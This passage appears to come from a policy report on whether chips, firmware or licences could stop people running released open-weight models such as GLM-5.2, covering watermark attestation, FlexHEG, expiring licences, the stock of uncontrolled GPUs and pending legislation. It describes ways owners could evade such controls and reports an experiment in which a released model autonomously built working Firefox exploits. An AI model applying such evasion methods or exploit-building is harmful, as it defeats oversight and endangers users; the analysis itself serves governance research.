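C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain only unaltered layers, and the bottom counts all possible samples. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the device samples four at a time. If four layers have been altered, the probability of escaping one check is:

C(32, 4) / C(36, 4) = 35,960 / 58,905 ≈ 0.61

The chance of escaping ten checks is 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. Ten checks cover 1,000 tokens, so the system would very probably catch the change during a long conversation but could easily miss it during a short answer. A single altered layer would have an 89 per cent chance of escaping one check and a 31 per cent chance of escaping ten. An attacker who replaced the whole model would fail the first check, because every layer would be wrong.

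### When the owner is the adversary

AttestLLM's security depends on assumptions that are more plausible when the attacker is a dishonest reseller than when the attacker is the device's owner. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports which parts of memory hold the model. They also assume that the attacker knows how the watermark works but not its secret bits, matrix or trigger texts, and cannot break into the protected environment.

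On an ordinary computer, the owner controls the operating system. They could keep the approved model in memory to pass the checks while running a different one that the operating system does not report as a language model. AttestLLM defends against this by verifying the operating system when the device starts. This works only if the owner cannot turn off the verification or install another operating system, so the manufacturer would have to lock the whole device.

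An owner can also spend months trying to extract the secrets from their device. Anyone who succeeded could use the published method to put the same bits into another model of the same design. One extraction would defeat the check on every device, unless each device had its own secrets and its own copy of the model.

AttestLLM is in effect an allowlist containing only the manufacturer's exact copy of the model. It would refuse the GLM-5.2 files on Hugging Face, which have no watermark, and even a harmless fine-tuned version of the installed model. A signed list of each layer's hash would probably work as well for this purpose without a secret watermark, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their test device ran the models on its main processor, so the results do not show whether the checks would work on a data-centre GPU or how much overhead they would add.

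### Recognising a model from arithmetic

Blocking unapproved models is harder on a general-purpose accelerator than on a device with one installed model. The same GPU may run both language models and weather simulations, so it needs a way to identify which calculations to block.

To enforce a denylist, the chip would need to recognise GLM-5.2 and its disguised derivatives from arithmetic alone. An inference engine has files that name each matrix and layer, but the chip receives only blocks of numbers, and the owner's software controls how they are divided and when they are sent. In many networks, that software can also double every number in one matrix and halve those in the next without changing the answer. Comparing weights can detect some disguised models, but only if it is clear which matrices belong together. A user could conceal that grouping, although the model would probably run more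 slowly.

Research on identifying computing work from hardware signals has so far distinguished AI training from other computing, but not one model from another. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and reports that classifiers using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of network. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguised their work.

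Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone who did not mind being caught could disguise a forbidden program by changing it repeatedly until the classifier accepted it. The changes might make the program less efficient, which would deter some people. Classifiers should work better against those who need to avoid detection, because an inspector could recheck old logs with an improved classifier. But someone running a model at home has little reason to fear this if nobody collects the logs.

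Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that even a chip that recognised every model could not tell whether a user searching for security holes intended to repair or exploit them. Filters on prompts have the same limitation.

An allowlist in a chip, like one in an inference engine, would refuse disguised models, but also every harmless new version that nobody had approved yet. Training is a bigger problem, because each training step changes the weights and produces a model that isn't on the list. The rule could exempt training, but a training step begins with the same calculation that a model uses to answer a prompt, so a user could run an unapproved model by doing that part of the step and skipping the rest.

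The chip would also have to distinguish AI models from other programs, or its owner would need approval for every game and scientific program. But a user could present GLM-5.2 as a physics simulation, which may also multiply large matrices.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to make the calculations easier to identify. Programmers could be limited to an approved set of commands, or they could declare each operation while a separate processor recomputed random samples to check the declarations. Both methods would require programmers to change how they work, and the second also needs substantial research before anyone could deploy it.

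The forum author's exemption for less powerful models would avoid many of these conflicts, but a chip cannot readily measure how dangerous a model is. The number of connected chips is easier to measure, and Petrie and colleagues suggest a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Such limits make more sense for training, which can take many thousands of chips, than for running a finished model. The weights of NVIDIA's four-bit version of GLM-5.2 need about 465 GB, so four H200s, with 564 GB in total, can hold them. To block that model, a limit would have to allow at most three H200s, and users could still keep part of the model in slower main memory.

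### The FlexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for a chip that enforces rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came up with the idea. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, and the agency commissioned a longer study, published in 2025. FlexHEG was meant to help governments verify and enforce agreements on advanced AI, but the same hardware could in principle apply rules about released weights.

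The design adds a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the rest of the machine. This processor can read, block and encrypt data and instructions passing in either direction, and it can sign statements about what the chip has done. Its design would be public so that rival governments could inspect it for hidden functions.

A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both processors. One way to build it is to embed a fine conductive mesh in the walls and monitor the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts or drills through it. If the device detects such a change, it would erase its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it.

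The rules are software, so the responsible parties can change them after the chip has been sold. The guarantee processor accepts an update only if enough of them have signed it, for example five of seven governments. To stop owners from ignoring new rules, the processor could require an update every three months and block the chip without one. To protect owners from oppressive rules, the 2024 version suggested a permanently approved set of basic rules to which any owner could return. Petrie and Aarne later pointed out that if this fallback had a security hole, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

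An update could instruct every FlexHEG device to refuse GLM-5.2. The guarantee processor could compare weights with a list as they enter the chip, but it would face the same difficulties with disguised models, fine-tuning and other kinds of computing. Petrie and colleagues conclude that fully automatic checking on the device is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because malicious intent does not show up in the calculations and many safety properties still lack definitions precise enough for a machine to test. They expect owners would have to share some information with the authorities and accept occasional inspections.

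They are more optimistic about models that have not been released. FlexHEG devices could encrypt a model as soon as they had trained it and let it run only on other approved devices, with its safeguards in place. This is similar to key release, but with stronger physical protection.

The enclosure is hard to engineer. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure must let it out without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under a US standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, and suspect that governments could break even the best current enclosures. Encryption would also use some of the chip's computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighbouring GPUs would take about 3 per cent of that power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory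 about 11 per cent.

One suggestion is that outside developers start with the network card, because it is easier to replace than a part of the AI chip. A network card can monitor traffic between servers and may be able to read the GPU's memory. However, eight GPUs in one server can run GLM-5.2 with little network traffic. The card would then have to rely on what it reads from memory, which an attacker might be able to falsify.

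### Licences that expire offline

A simpler approach is to make the chip stop working unless somebody regularly renews its permission to run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a means of slowing or stopping the chip. It works as follows:

1. The authority signs a digital licence for a particular chip and a fixed amount of computation.
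2. The chip checks the signature with a public key stored in memory that the owner cannot change.
3. A meter counts the work done, for example in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner supplies a new licence.

Each licence names the only chip it works on. Licences are also numbered, and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The chip doesn't have to be online, since the owner can fetch the licence on another computer and copy it across. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the result a "controllable pause button", because the authority can halt chips by declining to renew their licences.

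Intel On Demand already uses part of this idea by requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain features of their processors. According to Ansari, an earlier proposal from RAND would reduce an unlicensed GPU to 1 per cent of its performance. However, Intel's customers are paying for extra features, while a GPU owner would lose nearly all of the chip's value if the authority refused to renew the licence.

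That owner would have a strong reason to attack the meter or the signature check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip to avoid a single point of failure. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as an addition or the routing of data. When the chip is turned on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and won't work until the authority signs a licence for that number. Each operation then reduces the block's allowance by one, and the block stops at zero.

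An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that so few transistors leave room for the defences found in bank cards, such as protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power consumption.

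Petrie's design is mainly meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. This goal is sensible if the danger is that someone will secretly train a powerful model, but it fits released weights less well, because an attacker who unlocked eight chips could run GLM-5.2.

Licences avoid the recognition problem because they don't depend on which model the chip is running. They could therefore allow a licensed chip to run GLM-5.2 and prevent an unlicensed one from running even an approved model. Petrie leaves licences for specific model weights to future work. The closest alternative so far is Petrie and Aarne's suggestion that the authority renew a licence only after seeing evidence of how the owner used the chip.

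Chip licences that expire would make attestation more useful against someone who already has the weights, because the owner would need the verifier's approval again to renew. Auditors could examine the chip's records using methods too slow to run on the chip itself, and ask questions about doubtful cases. But under a three-month licence, a user could run a forbidden model for up to three months before auditors checked. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for every owner, including those who had done nothing wrong.

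### Feasibility and timing

Ansari rates embedded off-switches, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A FlexHEG demonstration project began in 2024, using ready-made parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, but it was not intended to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

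The published time estimates include both designing the hardware and waiting for it to replace older chips:

| Estimate | Approach | Development | Replacement of older chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | Firmware update or added parts, if integration is easy | Not given separately | Not given separately | 2 to 4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Hardware built into new accelerators | 1 to 4 years | 2.7 to 3.9 years | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
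| Ansari | On-chip controls | 1.5 to 4 years | 4 years | 5.5 to 8 years |

Ansari takes these figures from earlier research. They count from when a leading chip company begins serious work, so by that estimate an announcement in December 2026 would mean mid-2032 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne's replacement figure is the time until older chips are no longer useful for developing the most advanced models, but those chips could keep running released models for much longer.

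Gomes considered control through trusted execution environments practical for smaller models, but thought larger ones would need the GPU inside the protected area. NVIDIA's newer servers now allow this, which reduces one technical obstacle. However, the owner can still switch the protection off, and the GPU will then run an unapproved model.

The required level of security depends on the attacker. Ansari expects companies trying to avoid costs or reporting rules to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware and careful design can address. Wealthy criminal groups could also attack the hardware, for instance by disturbing a chip's power supply as it checks a licence. A government laboratory could edit the circuits of individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would be impractical. Ansari therefore argues that protection need only make cheating more expensive than compliance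 for the first two groups, and leave evidence when a government cheats. This is a reasonable standard for an agreement on large-scale training, but a group that wants to run one released model can attack only a few chips, or use older ones without the mechanism.

Proposals for international agreements nevertheless rely on these controls. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four include kill-switches, three include offline licences, and four require an authority to approve training runs in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring technically sufficient for chips in known facilities, with cutting power to the whole facility as a last resort. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden facilities, because small ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Their analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer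 GPUs or ordinary processors, which can run many released models.

### iPhones and mining cards

Apple and NVIDIA have both sold hardware that restricts what its owner can run, with very different results. An iPhone runs only software with a signature that Apple accepts. In the early years, many owners removed this restriction, a practice called jailbreaking. According to a reply to *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, nobody has published a jailbreak for a recent iPhone with a recent version of its operating system, despite considerable interest in finding one. The protection stops ordinary owners from installing whatever they like, although spyware companies have continued to break into iPhones for government clients.

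NVIDIA's restriction on cryptocurrency mining lasted about fifteen months. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. NVIDIA announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed, and later applied the limit to other cards. In March it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit from the RTX 3060. By August a popular mining program could recover about 70 per cent of full speed on limited cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them.

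NVIDIA's mining limiter resembles a denylist, because it was meant to let cards run everything at full speed except one kind of calculation. Ethereum mining used a single published algorithm, which should be far easier to recognise than a family of language models that anyone can modify. Miners needed only software to defeat the limit, and others could download it once somebody had written it. The limiter still reduced miners' earnings for a time, so a similar control on AI models might cause some delay.

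Apple's allowlist has lasted longer, but Apple controls the whole device and reviews the software most owners install. Macs with M-series chips run programs their owners have compiled themselves, including llama.cpp, although the reply suggests that these chips enforce the same rule. Few buyers of data-centre GPUs would accept a system as closed as the iPhone's, since they buy the chips to run their own programs.

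Even the iPhone does not restrict released weights. Several apps in the App Store let people download small models from Hugging Face and run them on the phone. Apple approves the app's code, but the weights are data that the app opens, like a photograph or a song.

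## Graphics processors already in use

Even if engineers solved the problem of recognising models and every accelerator sold from tomorrow blocked GLM-5.2, people could still run it on the processors they already own. The value of such a block therefore depends on how many of these processors exist, how long they will last and how much harm someone could do with a single machine.

### The size of the stock

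The research group Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates for data-centre accelerators. It counts them in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed in eight-bit arithmetic with that of an NVIDIA H100. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, because new chips take time to install.

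The total has probably doubled since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction in July 2026, have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million, although the calculation mixes unfinished sites with working chips. Growth at the 2025 rate would have brought the stock to a similar figure, 38 million, by the end of July.

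All these figures are approximate. According to the documentation for Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*, the highest plausible figure for most estimates is about twice the lowest. The database also leaves out smaller chipmakers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

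H100-equivalents measure speed, but whether a model fits on a machine depends on memory. NVIDIA's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 of an H100 but has 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* includes about 960,000 H20s sold in 2024, or only 144,000 H100-equivalents. It also includes about 900,000 A100s from 2022 and 2023. These older cards cannot supply attestation reports because they have no trusted execution environment.

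Epoch AI leaves out gaming cards, and no one appears to have published a count of the consumer GPUs and Apple computers that can run models. Industry estimates put yearly sales at tens of millions of graphics cards and more than 20 million Macs. Apple began moving the Mac to its M-series chips in late 2020, so it has probably sold around 100 million Macs with them. Nearly all of those can run a model with 8 billion parameters at four bits per parameter, which needs about 4 GB for its weights. A few can run much larger models. In March 2025 Apple introduced a desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory, enough for GLM-5.2 at four bits per parameter, though it would answer more slowly than a server.

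### Three years of controlled sales

A simple example shows how a rule on new chips would change the stock. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The stock is 44 million H100-equivalents when the rule takes effect, and none of these chips has the control.
2. Total capacity doubles every year.
3. Every new chip has a control that works.
4. No old chip stops working.

After t years, the uncontrolled share of capacity is:

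uncontrolled share = 1 / 2ᵗ

| Years since the rule took effect | Total capacity (million H100-equivalents) | Uncontrolled capacity (million) | Uncontrolled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 | 100% |
| 1 | 88 | 44 | 50% |
| 2 | 176 | 44 | 25% |
| 3 | 352 | 44 | 12.5% |

The uncontrolled share falls to one eighth in three years. If capacity tripled each year, as it did in 2025, the share would fall below 4 per cent. In both cases, there would still be 44 million uncontrolled H100-equivalents.

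The first assumption overstates the rule's effect, because nobody can buy a chip with such a control today. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop. Meanwhile, companies would keep buying ordinary chips. If capacity doubled every year, the stock of chips without controls would reach about 124 million H100-equivalents after 18 months and about 700 million after four years.

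The fourth assumption is too harsh, because chips wear out or become uneconomic. Epoch AI puts the typical service life of an AI chip at three to six years, though it acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. If development began in December 2026 and took 18 months, sales of uncontrolled chips would end in mid-2028, and the last of those chips would be six years old in mid-2034.

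Owners currently have good reason to keep old chips running. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A cloud company may still replace working GPUs because new ones earn more from the same electricity and floor space, then sell the old ones. Second-hand buyers are likely to be smaller and harder for a regulator to supervise.

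### A trillion parameters on one server

A model with a trillion parameters is larger than GLM-5.2 and close in size to the biggest released models. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB. A standard server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory, which leaves 140 GB for the intermediate results the engine stores as it runs.

Four-bit files can be larger than the simple calculation gives, and NVIDIA's version of GLM-5.2 is about 23 per cent larger. With the same increase, the trillion-parameter model would need about 617 GB and would barely fit, leaving room only for short texts. Eight H200s, with 1,128 GB of memory, would hold it comfortably.

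NVIDIA had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s by October 2025, excluding sales to China, according to a statement by Huang that Epoch AI uses to check its own estimates. These would fill 500,000 servers of eight GPUs each, but the true number of servers is somewhat lower because some of the chips are in other kinds of machine and some will have failed. NVIDIA had also shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs, most of them in racks of 72. A rack of B200s has enough memory for about 20 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

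A determined user needs only one of these servers. In the three-year example, all the existing servers remain available, and each is as useful as before, even though together they make up a small share of the world's computing power.

One machine can be enough to do serious damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, a newer released model from Z.ai. Working offline and without human help, the model studied published security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks were web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, though the researchers think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. Firefox has more than 200 million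 users, and an attacker could use one such page against many of them until they installed the fix. The harm would depend much more on the number of victims than on the amount of computing power.

### The comparison with ozone-depleting chemicals

Gomes accepts that old accelerators will stay outside any hardware rules for years and calls this "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one". Gomes argues that a rule needs to cover only new computing power, because the uncontrolled share will shrink as controlled chips spread. Gomes compares this with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and with the end of leaded petrol. Both succeeded while allowing several years for the transition and holding new production to stricter standards.

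The comparison works for harms that grow with total use. In the example, uncontrolled capacity after three years would be 352 million H100-equivalents without the rule and 44 million with it. If the harm were proportional to uncontrolled capacity, the rule would prevent seven eighths of it. Some misuse of AI may roughly fit this pattern. For example, criminals who send millions of personalised scam messages, or run thousands of agents that search the internet for badly protected computers, need more capacity as they expand.

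It works badly for a harm that one server could cause. A single old refrigerator leaking chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals the treaty restricted, did almost nothing to the ozone layer, so it hardly mattered that a few kept leaking. Suppose instead that each of N uncontrolled servers has an independent chance p of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance of at least one incident is:

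P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in 100,000 and N is 500,000, P is over 99 per cent. If seven eighths of the servers disappeared, leaving 62,500, P would still be about 46 per cent. The value of p is invented, but for any risk of this kind, a large cut in the number of machines can reduce the chance of an incident by a much smaller proportion. The formula is optimistic, because a determined user would look for an uncontrolled server, and a rule on new chips does not remove any of those already in use.

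Restrictions on new supplies of CFCs and leaded petrol affected equipment that people already owned, because old air conditioners needed more CFCs when they leaked and old cars needed more fuel. Ending the sale of uncontrolled chips would not affect existing GPUs in the same way, because a GPU runs on electricity and software that its owner already has.

Gomes's case is stronger for the rules the paper suggests starting with. New hardware would keep signed records of large training runs, tie copies of the most capable models to approved installations, and regularly confirm that it was following the rules. Developers train leading models on large numbers of recent chips, so controlling new chips would bring much of this training under supervision within a few years. The rule tying copies to approved installations could apply only to models whose developers had not already published the weights.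 Gomes says these initial rules would not restrict how people deploy models.

### Whether old chips become too weak

Larger future models would be more expensive to run on the uncontrolled stock of chips, but would not make those chips useless. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 5,000 GB of memory at four bits per parameter, or eight of the 640 GB servers. Someone could connect eight servers, but they would have to buy or rent them all, and sending data between them would slow the model down.

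New chips' performance at running models is also improving faster than their peak speeds suggest. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its eight-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Commercial hosts will have to replace old chips to keep their prices competitive, and a rule on new chips would then apply to them. But someone running one model for a criminal purpose can keep using old chips, because they can tolerate a slower answer or a higher electricity bill.

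Manufacturers eventually stop supporting old hardware. In August 2025 NVIDIA released CUDA 13, which no longer supports the Volta generation of GPUs, launched in 2017. If NVIDIA supported the H100 and H200 for as long, it would drop them in about 2030. Their owners could keep using the last compatible driver and version of CUDA, and inference engine maintainers could keep supporting those versions. The loss of support would mostly affect companies that need security fixes and want to run the newest models.

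The falling cost of running AI makes old chips more useful. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months.

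Better hardware explains only part of that fall. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically delivered about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year. Dividing 13 by 1.3 leaves a factor of 10, which must come mainly from better models, more efficient software and lower prices. Better models and software would also help the owner of an old server. The factor of 10 is rough, because Li's result suggests that new chips contribute more than their peak speed indicates. The rate of price decline also varies by task, and Gomes cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis that found declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

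The best models of 2030 may be too large for a server bought in 2024, but by then a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will probably need much less hardware than GLM-5.2 does now. A rule on new chips would therefore be more useful against abilities that only the newest and largest models have than against those that released models already have, such as building attacks on a browser. The hardware needed for these existing abilities will become cheaper and more common, though the abilities might also become less dangerous as defenders use better models to find and fix faults first.

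Consumer computers may take longer than usual to replace. The market research company IDC forecasts that PC shipments will fall about 14 per cent in 2026 and again in 2027 (reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce and expensive. If sales stayed 14 per cent lower, replacing every PC would take about 16 per cent longer, so a five-year cycle would stretch to nearly six years. Fewer new uncontrolled PCs would be sold before a rule took effect, but people would keep the ones they had for longer.

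### Adding controls by update

Manufacturers might try to add controls to existing chips through firmware or driver updates. Gomes expects that existing hardware could perform only some of the functions proposed for FlexHEG. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power consumption and traffic between chips. New firmware could use one of these counters as the meter for an expiring licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter an accelerator but also the weakest against deliberate cheating, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for finding faults.

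An update could not add a tamper-proof enclosure or a second processor. It also would not solve the problem of recognising a model, so a licence that limited all use would be easier to add than a denylist.

The owner would still have to install the update. NVIDIA's signature requirement stops people from loading altered firmware, but they can keep the signed version they already have. A GPU can run a model without contacting NVIDIA, so the company would have no direct way to change a chip whose owner ignored the update, as nearly everyone who wanted to run a forbidden model would.

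Companies can make it inconvenient to refuse an update. In April 2010 Sony released an update for its PlayStation 3 games console that removed the option to install another operating system, such as Linux. Owners who declined it lost access to Sony's online service and could not play new games that needed the update. Some kept the old firmware because they used their consoles as computers, and Sony later paid to settle a lawsuit over the change. A GPU owner who runs GLM-5.2 offline depends on the manufacturer much less than a console owner who wants to play online.

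NVIDIA avoided this conflict when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on more of its cards in May 2021. It limited only newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, not those it had already sold.

A manufacturer could instead put the control in a new driver that owners would eventually want for other reasons, much as a developer could add a check to the first release of an inference engine that supports a new model. The control might affect future models that need the new driver, but existing engines already run GLM-5.2 with existing drivers.

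Updates would work best with large, law-abiding owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If those five companies installed an update, it would also apply to customers who rented GPUs from them. Someone could still run a model without the control on the remaining 29 per cent, which amounted to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as 725,000 eight-GPU H100 servers.

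### Huawei and other makers outside an agreement

The three-year example also assumed that every new chip had the control. An agreement among American companies and their allies would leave out Chinese chipmakers, the largest of which is Huawei. For Huawei's 2025 output, Epoch AI cites estimates of about 805,000 accelerators from the research company SemiAnalysis and 700,000 from the investment firm Bernstein. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

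Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, including around 812,000 from Huawei and 256,000 from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. Baidu's Kunlunxin and the chipmaker Cambricon delivered 116,000 each. An agreement that added only Huawei would leave out about half of these chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. Huawei's chips would therefore make little difference to the uncontrolled share of world computing capacity.

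Huawei's Ascend chips could run many copies of a released model. The Ascend 910C has 128 GB of memory, so eight of them have 1,024 GB, more than enough for a trillion parameters at four bits. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000 910Cs for 2025 would make about 82,000 sets of eight, and Bernstein's lower estimate of 350,000 would make about 44,000. Z.ai already publishes instructions for running its models on Ascend chips. A chip shortage may hold back Chinese companies that train leading models or serve millions of customers, but it would not prevent a small group from running GLM-5.2.

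For now, most of this hardware is probably in China. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. If NVIDIA's and AMD's new chips blocked popular models, foreign buyers would have a reason to buy Huawei's. However, Huawei might have few to export as long as Chinese demand exceeds its output.

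## Who could require these controls, and the case against them

A chipmaker or inference engine that blocked popular models would lose customers to competitors that did not, so neither has much reason to block them voluntarily. NVIDIA has more to lose than most, because people buy its chips to run released weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, names NVIDIA and the newly formed Little Tech Association as leaders of a successful campaign to defend open models. Engine maintainers want to support new models as soon as they appear.

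Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) repeats a claim, which the news site Axios attributed to a source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Most of these companies don't make the engines or chips that the controls would have to be built into. Google is a partial exception, since it designs its own accelerators and sells access to Gemini, but also releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

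A government would therefore probably have to require these controls. Chipmakers would be easier to regulate, because a few large companies make most accelerators and already need licences for many exports. An American law would bind engine maintainers who work for American companies, but not the volunteers in many other countries. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, suggests how lawmakers might treat maintainers. It makes companies that sell software responsible for its security, but gives organisations that support open-source projects lighter duties and exempts them from fines. It has no rule about which AI models a program may run. A law on model checks that made the same distinction would bind the company behind LM Studio and largely spare the llama.cpp project, whose code LM Studio uses.

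### The 2026 debate on open-weight models

In late July 2026 the US government threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which several rankings placed among the best models in the world. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology subject to export controls. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for it to buy chips, but would not affect anyone who already had its weights.

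Uren also reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. A Chinese restriction could reach the developers before they published the weights, which an American ban could not do.

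By mid-August the US administration had set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, but it apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that open models should undergo the same reviews as closed ones because they pose the same foreseeable risks. On this view, a review has no force unless the government can ban a model that fails it. MacCarthy thinks such a ban is possible because people who want a dangerous model have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and "those services can be reached by a US ban".

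Critics reply that only law-abiding companies would obey. MacCarthy answers that people say the same about gun laws, yet governments still ban guns and child abuse images. A ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. MacCarthy thinks the real enforcement problem is foreign data centres and companies beyond the reach of American law, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

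This argument is persuasive about ordinary companies, but it overstates how much a determined user depends on the large platforms. People can share weights directly with one another. In early 2023, about a week after Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which let users download them from each other's computers. A ban on hosting would work best against models that are unpublished and too large for most people's hardware.

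Uren and MacCarthy describe measures for developers, download sites and cloud hosts, but neither discusses rules for inference engines or for what a chip may run. The proposal for GPUs that check a model's safety certificate came from an online forum, not from a government. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. This is harder for software because US export rules cover advanced chips but generally do not cover freely downloadable programs such as llama.cpp.

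### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China, is the bill that comes closest to requiring a control inside AI chips. As introduced, it covers advanced chips in two categories of the US export-control list, 3A090 and 3A001.z, and the computers that contain them. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 and H200 are included, but most gaming cards and Apple computers are not fast enough to qualify. The bill requires a security mechanism only for chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries, so a GPU that stays in the United States does not need one.

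The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections at the customer's site would count, as would a chip that reports its location electronically. Rehman has no legal training but sensibly points out that a dishonest customer can move the evidence before inspectors arrive unless some inspections are unannounced.

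Rehman's main complaint is about the deadlines, which the committee lengthened:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
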